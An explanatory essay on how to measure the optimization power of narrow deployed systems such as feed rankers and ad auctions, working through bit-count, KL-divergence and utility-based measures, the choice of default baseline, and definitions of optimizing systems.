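# Measuring the optimization power of narrow deployed systems with simple objectives

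## What a narrow optimizer is and what its "power" could mean

A narrow optimizer is a deployed system that chooses among a limited set of actions to raise one simple measured quantity, its objective. Familiar examples are recommender systems, which fill social media and video feeds; search rankers, which order results; and advertising systems, which decide which ad a person sees. Their objectives are quantities a computer can log, such as clicks, watch time, purchases, or the number of days a user opens the app. Such recorded use of a platform is called engagement.

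A system is narrow if its task is narrow, even if it uses the same technology as a more general system. X (2026) ranks the posts in its main feed with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, using code ported from xAI's language model Grok-1. But the ranking model only predicts how likely a user is to like a given post, reply to it, report it and so on.

People who worry about these systems and people who don't both talk about the systems' "optimization power". The phrase can mean at least three different quantities, which are easier to tell apart when we look at a single decision.

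### One ranking decision

In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) reconstructed the usual procedure from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. They found much the same design wherever there was enough public information to tell.

When a user opens an app, automated moderation filters have already removed banned items. A step called candidate generation then cuts the pool to about 500 items that the user might want. The pool can hold billions of items, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), so this step has to be rough and use little compute per item. The ranker, a larger and more accurate model, then scores every candidate. A re-ranking step adjusts the order a little, for instance to keep one author from filling the screen, and the user sees the top of the list.

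The objective enters through the score. For each candidate the ranker predicts the probability of every action the platform cares about. X lists fifteen, among them liking, replying, sharing, lingering on a post, muting its author and reporting it. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products:

score = weight₁ × P(action₁) + weight₂ × P(action₂) + …

Actions that signal dislike carry negative weights. Here is an invented case with a weight of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −200 for a report:

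| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.13 |
| B | 4% | 2% | 0.02% | 0.04 + 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.20 |
| C | 5% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.05 + 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.15 |

The user sees B, then C, then A. Without the penalty for reports, the order would be C (0.35), B (0.24), A (0.15), even with the same predictions. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the weights. Pinterest tunes them to "business need", according to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025). Thorburn and colleagues report that other platforms personalize the weights, or let an algorithm choose the ones that most improve an overriding metric such as retention.

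Recommendation algorithms' predictions are less accurate than their reputation suggests. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The essay attributes these low rates to individuals not being very predictable. The systems do much better in the aggregate, both at finding posts that will appeal to many people and at matching niche posts to the few who want them.

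### One ad auction

Advertising systems work in the same way, but with bids added. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (Chen, 2025) uses LinkedIn as an example. When a user opens the feed, the system retrieves the campaigns that target that user, and a model predicts the probability of a click on each ad. The auction then ranks the ads by bid per click × predicted click probability × 1,000, which is the advertiser's expected cost for a thousand showings.

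Suppose a shoe shop bids $2.00 per click with a predicted click probability of 1%, a bank bids $5.00 with 0.3%, and a pizzeria bids $0.80 with 4%. Their scores are $20, $15 and $32, so the pizzeria wins despite bidding the least. Under a second-price rule, one of several in use, it would pay just enough to match the shoe shop's score, which is $0.50 per click (0.50 × 0.04 × 1,000 = 20). Google's *The ad auction* also states that the highest bidder need not win. Google's score also takes into account the quality of the advertiser's website, the context of the search and a minimum threshold for showing an ad.

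The formula doesn't measure whether the ad changed anything. Someone who searched for the pizzeria by name might have ordered anyway, but the auction would still treat that person as an excellent prospect. An advertising system can therefore be very good at predicting clicks while producing few incremental effects (outcomes that the ad caused).

### Bits and defaults

Measuring how much a system affected outcomes requires a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system were absent or replaced by a stated baseline. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposed measuring, in bits, how improbable an outcome at least as good as the actual one would have been under the default distribution. An improbability of *n* bits means a default probability of 1 in 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

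For example, suppose someone who wants heads arranges ten coins so that all ten show heads. Ten tosses of a fair coin would do as well one time in 1,024, so the result is worth 10 bits. Nine heads is worth only 6.5 bits, because 11 of the 1,024 possible sequences contain at least nine heads. Eight heads is worth 4.2 bits.

Now suppose the coins are lopsided and land heads nine times in ten. Ten heads in a row then has a default probability of about 35%, so the same result is worth only 1.5 bits. A reader commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an essay that compares several such measures, called the choice of default "the entire problem, basically". In practice, the default for a recommender could be a newest-first feed, a random order, last year's model or no app at all, and each would give a different number.

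A related quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares whole distributions rather than single outcomes. It is the average of the logarithm of each outcome's actual probability divided by its default probability, weighted by the actual probabilities. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time differs from a fair coin by 0.53 bits per toss, and a coin that always lands heads differs by 1 bit. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) A coin that lands tails 90% of the time also scores 0.53 bits, because KL divergence measures how much behaviour changed, not whether it changed toward the objective.

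### Three quantities under one name

"Optimization power" can mean selection strength, which is how small a share of its options the system selects, based on its own scores. It can also mean the realized effect, which is how far outcomes moved compared with the default, or the potential effect, which is how far the operator could move outcomes by running the system differently.

Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) explains why selection strength and realized effect differ in kind. A selection process has all its options available, so an observer can compare the chosen one with a random pick. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one attempt, so any claim about how narrow a target it hit depends on assumptions about what else could have happened. A ranker involves both, because it selects among 500 predicted scores and then a person does or doesn't click. If the predictions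 are worthless, the selection is just as strong but has no realized effect.

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) gives a formal version of potential effect. It defines a platform's performative power as the largest average change in people's behaviour that the platform could cause by changing its algorithm. The measured effect of any one change is therefore a lower bound on performative power. The definition doesn't require knowing the platform's objective or whether the platform achieves it. A later survey, *Performative Prediction* (2023), also applies the concept to the effect of something a platform has already done, which is close to realized effect.

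An invented case shows how much the three can differ. A ranker picks one video out of 500 near-copies, whose true click probabilities are spread evenly between 4.0% and 4.1%. It finds the best one, which a random pick would do one time in 500, so the selection strength is about 9 bits. The gain in clicks is tiny. In a million showings, the best video gets 41,000 clicks, while random picks would have gotten 40,500. As a KL divergence, the shift in clicking is about five millionths of a bit per showing. The platform may also hold other videos that would be clicked 12% of the time but that candidate generation never passes to the ranker. One change to that step would nearly triple the clicks, so the potential effect is large.

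A small amount of selection can also have a large effect. If a ranker has only two candidates, with click probabilities of 20% and 2%, choosing the better one takes one bit of selection and raises the click rate to 20%, from the 11% expected if it chose at random. The size of the candidate pool and the fineness of the scores are therefore poor guides to a ranker's effect on the world. How much the options differ and how much people respond to the difference matter more.

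### Objectives that stand in for something else

Clicks are usually a proxy objective, a stand-in for something harder to measure. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay explains that a company may care about revenue, or about whether users are happy and come back, but an algorithm can't use those goals to decide what to show one person at one moment. It can use engagement, because every post yields immediate feedback.

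Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the standard warning that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate before 2012, and clickbait thumbnails spread until the company switched to expected watch time. In 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by a score for "meaningful social interactions", meant to favour posts from friends and family over those from media and brands. By the essay's account, the change had the opposite effect, and content that provoked outrage gained reach. A system can thus have a strong realized effect on its proxy and no effect, or a harmful one, on what the proxy stood for. Any number for optimization power is therefore relative to a particular objective, and a number measured on the proxy may not hold for the underlying goal.

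### Where the system ends

What counts as "the system" also matters. The trained ranker is the smallest unit one could pick. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes YouTube's recommender as two nested optimizations. The inner one trains the ranking model to fit a proxy reward, which engineers construct from what users do in a session. The outer one searches for the configuration (the training algorithm, network architecture and reward definition) that does best on the company's main business metrics, using A/B tests, which are live experiments that give different versions to different groups of users.

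Engineers used to do this work, but at YouTube agents built on large language models now do part of it. One agent runs every five minutes to propose and score changes offline, and another decides once a day which candidates to test on live traffic. In one of its roles, the offline agent rewrites the reward after querying user logs for patterns, such as whether videos that people share also get more watch time. This outer loop can sometimes fix a reward that is a poor proxy for user satisfaction, which inner training cannot do. The fixes depend on experiments that take days or weeks, and they help only as far as the business metrics are themselves good proxies.

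Companies divide the work between agents and staff differently. At Meta, according to *MLE Agents* (2026), agents propose, implement, train and evaluate changes to search rankers, while engineers control the objective, the direction of the search and the final review. Some of the improvements were architectural changes that the team had never tried. In the deployment that *AutoLR* (2026) describes, engineers decide what enters an A/B test and what goes to all users. Such agents reduce the labour needed to test ideas. An advertising platform may run dozens of ranking models, each with its own objective, and *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026) estimates that trying one idea on one model takes a senior engineer days to weeks. Most combinations of model and technique are therefore never tried. If agents make trials much less laborious, the outer loop could become a much stronger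 optimizer while each deployed ranker keeps doing the same narrow job.

Creators and advertisers outside the company adapt to whatever the ranking rewards. Hardt and colleagues note that creators may change the length, type or description of their videos to suit the platform's predictions. Very short videos still dominate TikTok although the app dropped its length limit, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay suggests that this is because viewers finish them more often, which the algorithm counts as a strong signal. Advertisers have learned that pictures of earwax and toenail fungus draw enough clicks from morbid curiosity to do well in the auction. In effect, creators and advertisers do part of the optimizing, because the ranker can only pick from what exists and they supply new items that score higher. An A/B test that splits viewers into two groups will mostly miss this, since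 both groups choose from the same creators' output.

The essay's own view is that engineers have very little control over the results of this interaction. If that is right, a platform could have a large potential effect that its engineers can't direct.

Evidence about these quantities comes from theory, field experiments, simulations and proxies. Theorists have worked out measures in bits and measures of goal-directedness (how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal), mostly for toy worlds small enough to enumerate. Platforms and outside researchers run field experiments, including holdbacks, in which some users keep an older or simpler algorithm, and advertisers withhold ads from random groups of people to see who buys anyway. Simulations allow tests that nobody could run on a real population, but they depend on assumptions about how people respond.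 Compute, data and number of users are convenient proxies that an outsider can sometimes estimate without access to the platform, but they may reflect selection strength or reach more than any actual effect.

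## Theory: counting bits against a default outcome

Most attempts to put a number on optimization start from the 2008 measure by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI. Written as a formula, it is:

optimization power = −log₂ (default probability of doing at least this well)

If eight outcomes are equally likely, the second best scores 2 bits, because two of the eight, or 1 in 4, are at least that good. The best scores 3 bits. The worst scores 0, since every outcome is at least as good. When a system's results vary, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* averages the bits over the results the system produces.

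In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky also treats a high bit count as evidence of an optimizer, because it measures how surprising the outcome would be if there were none. A reader replied that this has the same weakness as a p-value. If any optimizer worth considering would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do as well only one time in 1,024. This objection matters less for a deployed recommender, because nobody doubts that the optimizer exists.

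*On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* describes a similar measure from biology called "functional information", which the biochemist Jack Szostak and coworkers introduced. It is the information, in bits, that a system needs to reach a given degree of function, such as how efficiently an enzyme speeds up a reaction.

Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to calculate exact values for most real problems. A simplified ranker is one of the exceptions.

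### The best of n candidates

Suppose a ranker draws *n* candidates at random from a huge pool, scores them without ties and shows the top one. The default is to show one random item from the pool.

The fraction of the pool that scores at least as high as a random candidate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The winner's fraction is the smallest of *n* such numbers. The negative natural logarithm of a random fraction follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the winner's score, in nats, is the largest of *n* exponential draws. On average this equals the harmonic number H<sub>*n*</sub> = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. The same sum gives the average time, in years, for *n* light bulbs to all burn out if they don't age and last a year on average. The first burns out after 1/*n* years on average, the next after a further 1/(*n* − 1), and the last after another full year. Dividing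 by ln 2 converts nats to bits.

For *n* = 1,000 the result is 10.8 bits. For *n* = 1, where the ranker has no alternatives to choose between, it is still 1.44 bits, because even a random item is better than some of the pool.

KL divergence doesn't have this problem. It compares the distribution of winners with the distribution of random items, and comes to ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats. That is 8.5 bits for *n* = 1,000 and zero for *n* = 1.

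| Candidates (*n*) | Yudkowsky's measure, H<sub>*n*</sub>/ln 2 | KL divergence | log₂ *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.23 | 2.02 | 3.32 |
| 100 | 7.48 | 5.22 | 6.64 |
| 500 | 9.80 | 7.53 | 8.97 |
| 1,000 | 10.80 | 8.52 | 9.97 |

The last column uses another default, a random pick from the same *n* candidates, which gives the earlier figure of about 9 bits for a ranker with 500 candidates. The three numbers for *n* = 500 differ by more than 2 bits, although they describe the same selection. They agree much better on comparisons, because doubling the number of candidates adds about one bit to each once *n* is large.

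One reader of Yudkowsky's proposal suggested calculating how many random tries it would take to match the observed choice. On average, the best of *N* random items beats a fraction *N*/(*N* + 1) of the pool. A feed whose picks beat 99% of the pool is therefore about as selective as taking the best of 99 random items, which is easier to picture than a number of bits.

The KL formula is also common in work on language models, where "best-of-n" means drawing *n* answers, scoring them with a reward model and keeping the top one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, disproved the widespread claim that the formula is exact and showed that it is an upper bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound from exponential draws, much as H<sub>*n*</sub> was derived. The true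 value can be far lower when the answers fall into only a few quality levels. If half the pool is good and half is bad, the best of 1,000 is practically always good, and raising the chance of a good answer from 50% to 100% counts as 1 bit, while the formula gives 8.5.

These measures describe selection by the ranker's own scores, but they also give an upper bound on the effect on users. If people respond to a video the same way however the ranker picked it, the data processing inequality implies that the KL shift in clicks or watch time from one showing can't exceed the KL shift in which video appears. The effect on users has no corresponding lower bound, because a ranker with worthless predictions selects just as strongly.

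### Utility as description length

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of outcomes, so it gives the same result whether the best video keeps a viewer watching one second or one hour longer than the runner-up. To include the size of such differences, theorists use utility functions, which give each outcome a number such that the system prefers the option whose outcomes have the higher average.

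johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, approached the problem through data compression. (The author is John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment.) An efficient code uses short descriptions for likely outcomes and long ones for unlikely outcomes, with −log₂ *P* bits for an outcome of probability *P*. Wentworth takes a utility function *u* and constructs an imaginary model of the world in which better outcomes are more likely:

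P(x) is proportional to 2<sup>αu(x)</sup>, where α is any positive number

Describing outcome *x* then takes a constant minus α*u*(*x*) bits, so pushing the real world toward outcomes with short descriptions is the same as raising expected utility.

The number of bits depends on the units of utility. Suppose a session ends with 0, 1 or 2 clicks, each click counts as one point of utility, and α is 1. The probabilities in the imaginary model are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the descriptions take 2.8, 1.8 and 0.8 bits. Moving a user from no clicks to two saves 2 bits. If each click counts as ten points instead, the system's preferences are the same, but the same move saves 20 bits. As *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out, the extra bits are the extra units of utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem defines utility functions only up to a choice of unit and zero point, so there is no correct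 unit.

In Wentworth's approach, the average description length equals the entropy of the outcomes (how unpredictable they are) plus their KL divergence from the imaginary model. Optimizing therefore means making the world more predictable, making it resemble a target, or both.

In the comments, localdeity objected that the size of a target has little to do with what is at stake. Suppose someone hates a random quarter of a world's 2<sup>100</sup> possible states. Avoiding that quarter might matter enormously to this person, but it only reduces the state space from 100 bits to 99.58. Wentworth thought this was the right result, because three quarters of all states is a large target and hitting it doesn't take much optimization. localdeity answered that the size of the target doesn't measure effort either. Typing 100 digits of one's choice picks out one possibility in 10<sup>100</sup>, while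 acquiring exactly a trillion dollars picks out about one in 10<sup>12</sup> and is much harder. Wentworth responded that money and energy are scarce and could have been used for optimization elsewhere, so the measure has to include the rest of the world. That may be right in principle, but it makes the measure much harder to apply to a single app.

### Six conditions and what satisfies them

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), Matt MacDermott and co-authors looked for a measure that takes utilities into account without depending on their units. They tried replacing Yudkowsky's share of default probability with a share of default utility, counted upward from the worst outcome. The resulting score depends on outcomes that never happen. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the best one scores 0.81 bits. Adding a catastrophe with a utility of minus one million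 and a probability of zero raises that score to 1.58 bits, although nothing about the system or the world has changed.

In a follow-up three months later, the same group wrote down six formal conditions. The measure takes a default distribution, the distribution that an action produces, and a utility function, and it should behave as follows:

1. Small changes in any of the three produce small changes in the score.
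2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves the score alone.
3. So does adding a constant to all utilities.
4. The score is zero if expected utility is the same as under the default.
5. Of two actions, the one with higher expected utility has the higher score.
6. If a system randomizes between two actions, its score is the corresponding weighted average of their scores.

They also had an informal condition that the measure should be interesting and not weird. In particular, it should be more than a restatement of expected utility.

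They then proved that the six formal conditions leave little room for the informal one. Condition 6 implies that the score is an average of numbers attached to single outcomes. By condition 5, averages of those numbers must rank all possible actions exactly as expected utility does, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem says that two sets of numbers with this property can differ only in their unit and zero point. Condition 4 sets the zero point at the default. What remains is:

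optimization power = (expected utility with the system − expected utility by default) ÷ a scale

The scale can depend on the default and the utilities. MacDermott and co-authors left open the possibility that some clever choice of scale would be illuminating, but took the proof as moderately strong evidence against this.

This result is disappointing for a general theory of optimization but rather convenient for measuring a recommender. A commenter on the first post had suggested using the standard deviation of utility under the default as the scale. This choice meets all six conditions as long as utility varies at all under the default, and it gives a standardized effect size, which experimenters already report.

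In 2012, Alex Altair, a researcher in the theory of agents, tentatively proposed measuring optimization power as the rate of change of expected utility divided by the absolute value of current expected utility. For a comparison with a default, this becomes the percentage change, the usual way to report an A/B test. It fails condition 3, because percentage changes depend on where the scale puts zero. If average satisfaction rises from 4.0 to 4.2 on a scale of 1 to 7, that's a 5% gain. If the same scale is relabeled 0 to 6, the gain becomes 6.7%. Clicks and minutes don't have this problem because they have a natural zero.

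Yudkowsky's measure fails conditions 1, 4 and 5. The counterexample to condition 5 reuses the utilities 0, 3 and 4, which are equally likely by default. We can think of them as minutes of viewing. System A always gets 3 minutes. System B gets 0 minutes half the time and 4 minutes the other half.

| | Average minutes | Yudkowsky's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 2.33 | 0.72 bits |
| System A | 3 | 0.58 bits |
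| System B | 2 | 0.79 bits |

System A's result has a default probability of two in three, so it's worth 0.58 bits. System B reaches the best outcome, worth 1.58 bits, half the time. B therefore scores higher than A on average, even though replacing the default with B would reduce the platform's viewing time. The default also scores higher than A.

Altair holds that optimization concerns only an ordering of states, and that utilities belong to agents, which need them to choose between gambles. For example, someone who ranks five states from A up to E can't choose between a 70% chance of D (otherwise B) and a 60% chance of E (otherwise A) without knowing how much better E is than D. Natural selection never makes this calculation, but a ranking system makes it constantly, because each score it computes is a weighted sum of probabilities. A measure that ignores how much better one state is than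 another therefore leaves out information that this kind of system uses.

### The least disturbance that does as well

The follow-up post also presented a proposal by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant that meets the first five conditions and drops the sixth. Garrabrant starts with KL divergence as a neutral measure of how much an action disturbs the world. The score is the smallest disturbance of the default that would achieve at least the same expected utility:

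optimization power = minimum of KL(default ‖ *q*), over all distributions *q* with expected utility at least as high as the system's

Disturbance beyond this minimum does not add to the system's score. If a system lowers expected utility, its score is negative, and the magnitude is the smallest disturbance of the system's own results that would return expected utility to the default level.

System A raised average viewing from 2.33 to 3 minutes by making 3 minutes a certainty, which is a drastic change. Giving 0, 3 and 4 minutes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 would produce the same average with a much smaller change. Of the distributions with that average, this one is closest to the default, at a distance of 0.14 bits, so A scores 0.14 bits. System B scores −0.02 bits, so A now ranks above B, which is the sensible order.

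Without condition 6, a single outcome no longer has a meaningful value in bits, and using a system only part of the time can give a surprisingly low score. For example, if the default is a fair coin, a device that makes it land heads 90% of the time scores 0.74 bits. If the device is switched on for a random half of the tosses, it produces 70% heads and scores only 0.13 bits. Dropping the condition is probably tolerable for recommenders, since platforms care more about click rates over many showings than about any one click.

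The order of the two distributions inside the KL divergence also matters, so a figure in "bits of KL" means little unless the direction is given. Garrabrant's formula averages over the default's probabilities, whereas the best-of-n calculation averages over the system's. A device that makes a fair coin land heads every time is worth 1 bit in the best-of-n direction. In Garrabrant's direction its value is infinite, because the default gives half its probability to an outcome that can no longer happen. For best-of-n, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* gives a bound of *n* − 1 − ln *n* nats in the reversed direction. With 1,000 candidates that is about 1,430 bits, compared with 8.5 in the best-of-n direction.

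### Who chooses the default?

None of these proposals supplies the default distribution. The commenter who called it the entire problem gave the example of getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A good default would assign the taco a lower probability in the desert. But constructing that default requires already knowing how hard each outcome is to bring about, which is close to what the measure was supposed to determine.

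Treating all conceivable outcomes as equally likely doesn't help. Another commenter imagined adding a huge number of outcomes that violate the laws of physics to the list and ranking them all at the bottom. Anything that actually happened would then seem highly optimized.

Suppose only one upload in a billion is as good as the video a feed chose, but one item in eight on a simple most-popular list would do as well. The choice is worth 30 bits against a random upload and 3 bits against the list. The other 27 bits come from avoiding videos that almost nobody would have watched. Yudkowsky noticed that people make this adjustment automatically, crediting a machine only for what it adds beyond the solutions that seem obvious to them. A most-popular list is a reasonable stand-in for the obvious solution, but somebody still has to choose it as the baseline.

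Demski raised a different difficulty in 2023. Suppose a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You expect to arrive, even though you can't predict the turns. To measure the friend's optimization power, you might compare the trip with one that makes random turns, but that baseline conflicts with your expectation of arriving. To construct it, you have to forget that the driver is competent while remembering everything else about the city, which requires already knowing which part of the world is the driver. Demski concluded that the measure is better for checking optimizers already located than for finding them.

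Demski's alternative avoids the artificial baseline and requires only the honest beliefs of an observer, Alice. She regards Bob as optimizing for a goal if, after learning Bob's choice, she would make the same choice herself to pursue that goal. However, this test gives a yes-or-no answer and only a partial ranking of optimizers.

For a recommender, the driver is easy to find because it runs on servers that the company can switch off. Removing its past effects is harder, because the videos that creators made to rank well and the users' habits would still be there the next day.

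A third worry is that the default is subjective. One critic argued that no outcome would surprise an observer who knew everything, so nothing would count as an optimizer. In reply, another participant described a robot that tidies a room. Without the robot, the room would be tidy with a probability of 1 in 2,048, so a tidy room is worth 11 bits. Watching the robot work doesn't reduce the bit count, because the probability is for a room without a robot. Becoming more certain that such a room would stay messy increases the count. An experiment can replace the imagined default by setting up the same messy room twice and putting the robot in only once. Platforms can do the equivalent by giving some users a different feed.

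### Rare, difficult and important

Even with an agreed default, bits measure only how rare an outcome is. Several objections come from readers who expected bits to measure something else.

One problem is that the bit count ignores how hard an outcome was to achieve. If one button produces the best possible world and another produces a taco, both are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores vastly more bits. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* compared two puzzles. The first is to find the number that, added to a given number, makes a given total, and the second is to find values that make a complicated logical formula true. The puzzles can be set up so that a random guess has the same chance of solving either, in which case their solutions score the same number of bits. But a pocket calculator can solve the first, while nobody knows an efficient general method for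 the second.

Yudkowsky replied to similar complaints that effort depends on who is searching. The same problem can be hard for one mind and trivial for another, so impressiveness has to be a more complicated notion built on top of optimization power. This seems right here, because whether a feed changes what people do doesn't depend on how hard its engineers had to work. But it also means that a high score isn't evidence that a system is sophisticated.

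A second objection is that bits don't measure importance. *How to measure optimisation power* observes that an AI might find a solution ten thousand bits rarer than the best human one but only slightly better, and that such an AI would be nothing to fear. Defenders answered that the small gain is due to the problem. If half of all solutions already achieve 99% of the possible value, another hundred bits of search can't add much, but a measure of search should still record that the search took place. The ranker choosing among near-identical videos was an example. The defence is coherent, but it implies that a regulator can't judge from bits alone whether a system matters.

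More generally, Altair argued that people who found the measure unsatisfying were asking it to be a definition. Length measures, in one sense, how much of an object there is, but "a thing that has length" isn't what "object" means. In the same way, Altair defines optimization as a system's state moving up an ordering, and Yudkowsky's bits measure how much of it has occurred. Critics replied that probabilities, unlike length, are a property of the observer rather than the object. One participant hoped to replace probabilities with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a state, but was still working out the mathematics. According to *Optimization*, an introductory wiki page, researchers also have no agreed definition of optimization, formal or intuitive.

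### Defaults that remove only the information

Some later proposals sidestep the problem of imagining a world without the optimizer. They keep the system and take away what it knows.

In *Do-Divergence*, the default is a system that takes the same actions equally often but without looking. The example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that opens and closes a tiny door between two chambers of gas to gather all the molecules on one side. A blind demon would open the door just as often but at random moments, and the gas would stay evenly spread. The post proves that the KL divergence between the actual and blind results is at most the mutual information between the demon's observations and its actions, which is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. Gathering *n* molecules on one side is an *n*-bit change, so the demon's actions must carry at least *n* bits about the molecules.

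For a recommender, the blind version would show the same overall mix of videos but give each user a feed meant for somebody else. Suppose there are two videos and two equally common types of user, who click on the right video 20% of the time and the wrong one 2% of the time. A ranker that always matches them correctly uses one bit of information per user. Its click rate is 20%, compared with 11% for shuffled feeds. The divergence between these rates is 0.05 bits, well below the one-bit bound.

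Measuring against this default captures only the effect of personalization. A platform that showed every user the same irresistible video would score zero, however many hours people watched it.

A related 2004 theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd compares a system with the best possible blind one instead of a shuffled one. *When Bits of Optimization Imply Bits of Modeling* explains that any reduction in entropy beyond the most a blind policy could achieve requires at least as many bits of mutual information with the environment. In the post's example, a computer secretly picks a random string of five binary digits and a player enters a guess. If the guess is right, the output is all zeros; otherwise it's the computer's string. The best blind guess leaves 4.94 bits of entropy in the output. Seeing one digit first reduces this to 4.85, two digits to 4.63, and all five to zero. Having the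 information doesn't guarantee a reduction, since a player who sees all five digits and always enters their opposites doesn't reduce the entropy at all.

However, entropy is a strange objective for a recommender. A feed that raises the chance of a click from 5% to 20% makes the user's behaviour less predictable, raising its entropy from 0.29 to 0.72 bits.

*Goal-Directed Optimisation Requires Information*, a 2026 post, addresses this by measuring how close a system gets, in KL divergence, to a stated goal distribution. The baseline is the best policy that has access to only a specified part of the information. A system that gets closer to the goal than this policy must have extra information, up to a correction term. One of the post's examples is an agent that must go outside dressed for the weather. The new theorem gives a lower bound on what this agent must know about the weather, while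 the older one gives no useful bound because staying at home every day is a blind policy with perfectly predictable results. The post also gives an algorithm for approximating the baseline, provided that every outcome in the goal is achievable. The calculation uses only the goal and the way the environment responds to actions, so it doesn't require access to the system.

The choice between shuffled feeds and the best blind feed can change the answer considerably. Suppose now that 80% of users are of one type. Personalized feeds still get a click rate of 20%. Shuffled feeds get 14.2%, and the best blind feed, which shows everyone the majority's video, gets 16.4%. Personalization therefore raises the click rate by 5.8 percentage points over shuffled feeds and by 3.6 over the best blind feed.

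### Sequences of choices

A recommender makes many choices in a row, but most of the theory covers only a single choice. MacDermott and co-authors thought sequences of choices were the most interesting direction for further work, but didn't pursue them. They mention one natural requirement, that the power used to get from a first distribution to a third should equal the power used to get from the first to the second plus the power used to get from the second to the third.

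The measures for best-of-n don't add across stages. Suppose candidate generation produces items that are each the best of 1,000, and the ranker then picks the best of 1,000 of those by the same score. Together the two stages select the best of a million. KL divergence gives 8.5 bits for each stage, a sum of 17.0, but 18.5 bits for the combined selection. Yudkowsky's measure gives a sum of 21.6 bits, which is more than the 20.8 it gives for the combined selection.

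KL divergence adds up over time if we compare whole histories. The total is the sum of the average divergences at each step, given everything that has happened so far. The bound in *Do-Divergence* works this way, since the demon makes a long series of decisions about the door. But the default then has to be a history too. To measure a month of someone's feed this way, we'd need to know what the alternative system would have shown on day 30 to someone who had already used it for 29 days.

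Adding up bits over many people also creates a problem, because the total can be large even when the effect on each person is small. The ranker that chose among near-identical videos raised clicks by 1.2%, or about five millionths of a bit per showing. Over a billion independent showings, this comes to roughly 4,600 bits, because chance would almost never produce so many extra clicks. The total reflects how easily a statistician could distinguish the ranker's results from the default outcome, and it grows in proportion to the number of showings.

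## Theory: measuring how goal-directed a system is and what it could control

Bits measured against a default describe an outcome, but they don't show whether the system reached that outcome by optimizing or what else it could have brought about. Several theorists have therefore tried to measure properties of the system and its situation.

### Bottle caps and backup rankers

One could define an optimizer as a system that makes some quantity much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or behaved randomly. Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, objected that a bottle cap would then qualify, because it keeps in water that would otherwise spill or evaporate. But the cap is only a rigid object that somebody designed for that purpose.

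One possible answer is that a cap is easier to describe as a rigid object than as an optimizer. That answer doesn't work for Filan's other example, the human liver, because a liver is too complicated. A person without a liver would earn nothing, and it is hard to imagine any change to the liver alone that would make its owner much richer. Yet it seems absurd to describe the liver as optimizing its owner's bank balance.

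A video platform has many parts like this. If the servers that deliver the videos failed, watch time would fall to zero, so the servers pass the removal test more easily than the ranker does. But they deliver dull videos just as well as gripping ones.

The test can also miss a system that is optimizing. Filan's later *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes a fairly good Go player who thinks hard about every move. Unknown to the player, the champion Shin Jinseo is standing behind, ready to take over if the player blunders or vanishes. Removing the player would improve the chances of winning, although the player is clearly trying to win. Similarly, a platform may have a second ranker that takes over when the main one breaks down, so switching off the main ranker would barely reduce clicks. An experimenter could correctly report that the main ranker has a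 small incremental effect, but would be wrong to infer that it wasn't optimizing.

### Returning to the target after a disturbance

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that moves toward a small set of target states from any point in a much larger set of starting states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. For example, a program can find the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still arrives at 1.41421356. A satellite is not an optimizing system by this definition, because after a push it stays in its new orbit.

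The bottle cap fails this test because nothing brings a water molecule back once it gets outside the bottle. Flint rejects the question for the liver. The person and the surrounding economy together form an optimizing system, but there may be no answer to which part does the optimizing, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

By this definition, a ranker alone may not be an optimizing system. Flint's example of an AI system that isn't one is a neural network that identifies faces, since it only computes an output from an input. A ranker with fixed parameters similarly computes scores. It can handle the loss of the hundred most popular videos, because the next best ones move up, but if users' tastes change, it keeps showing what they used to like. A platform that retrains its ranker on new clicks every day will also recover from a change in tastes.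 In that case, the optimizing system is the ranker together with the training process and the users who supply the data.

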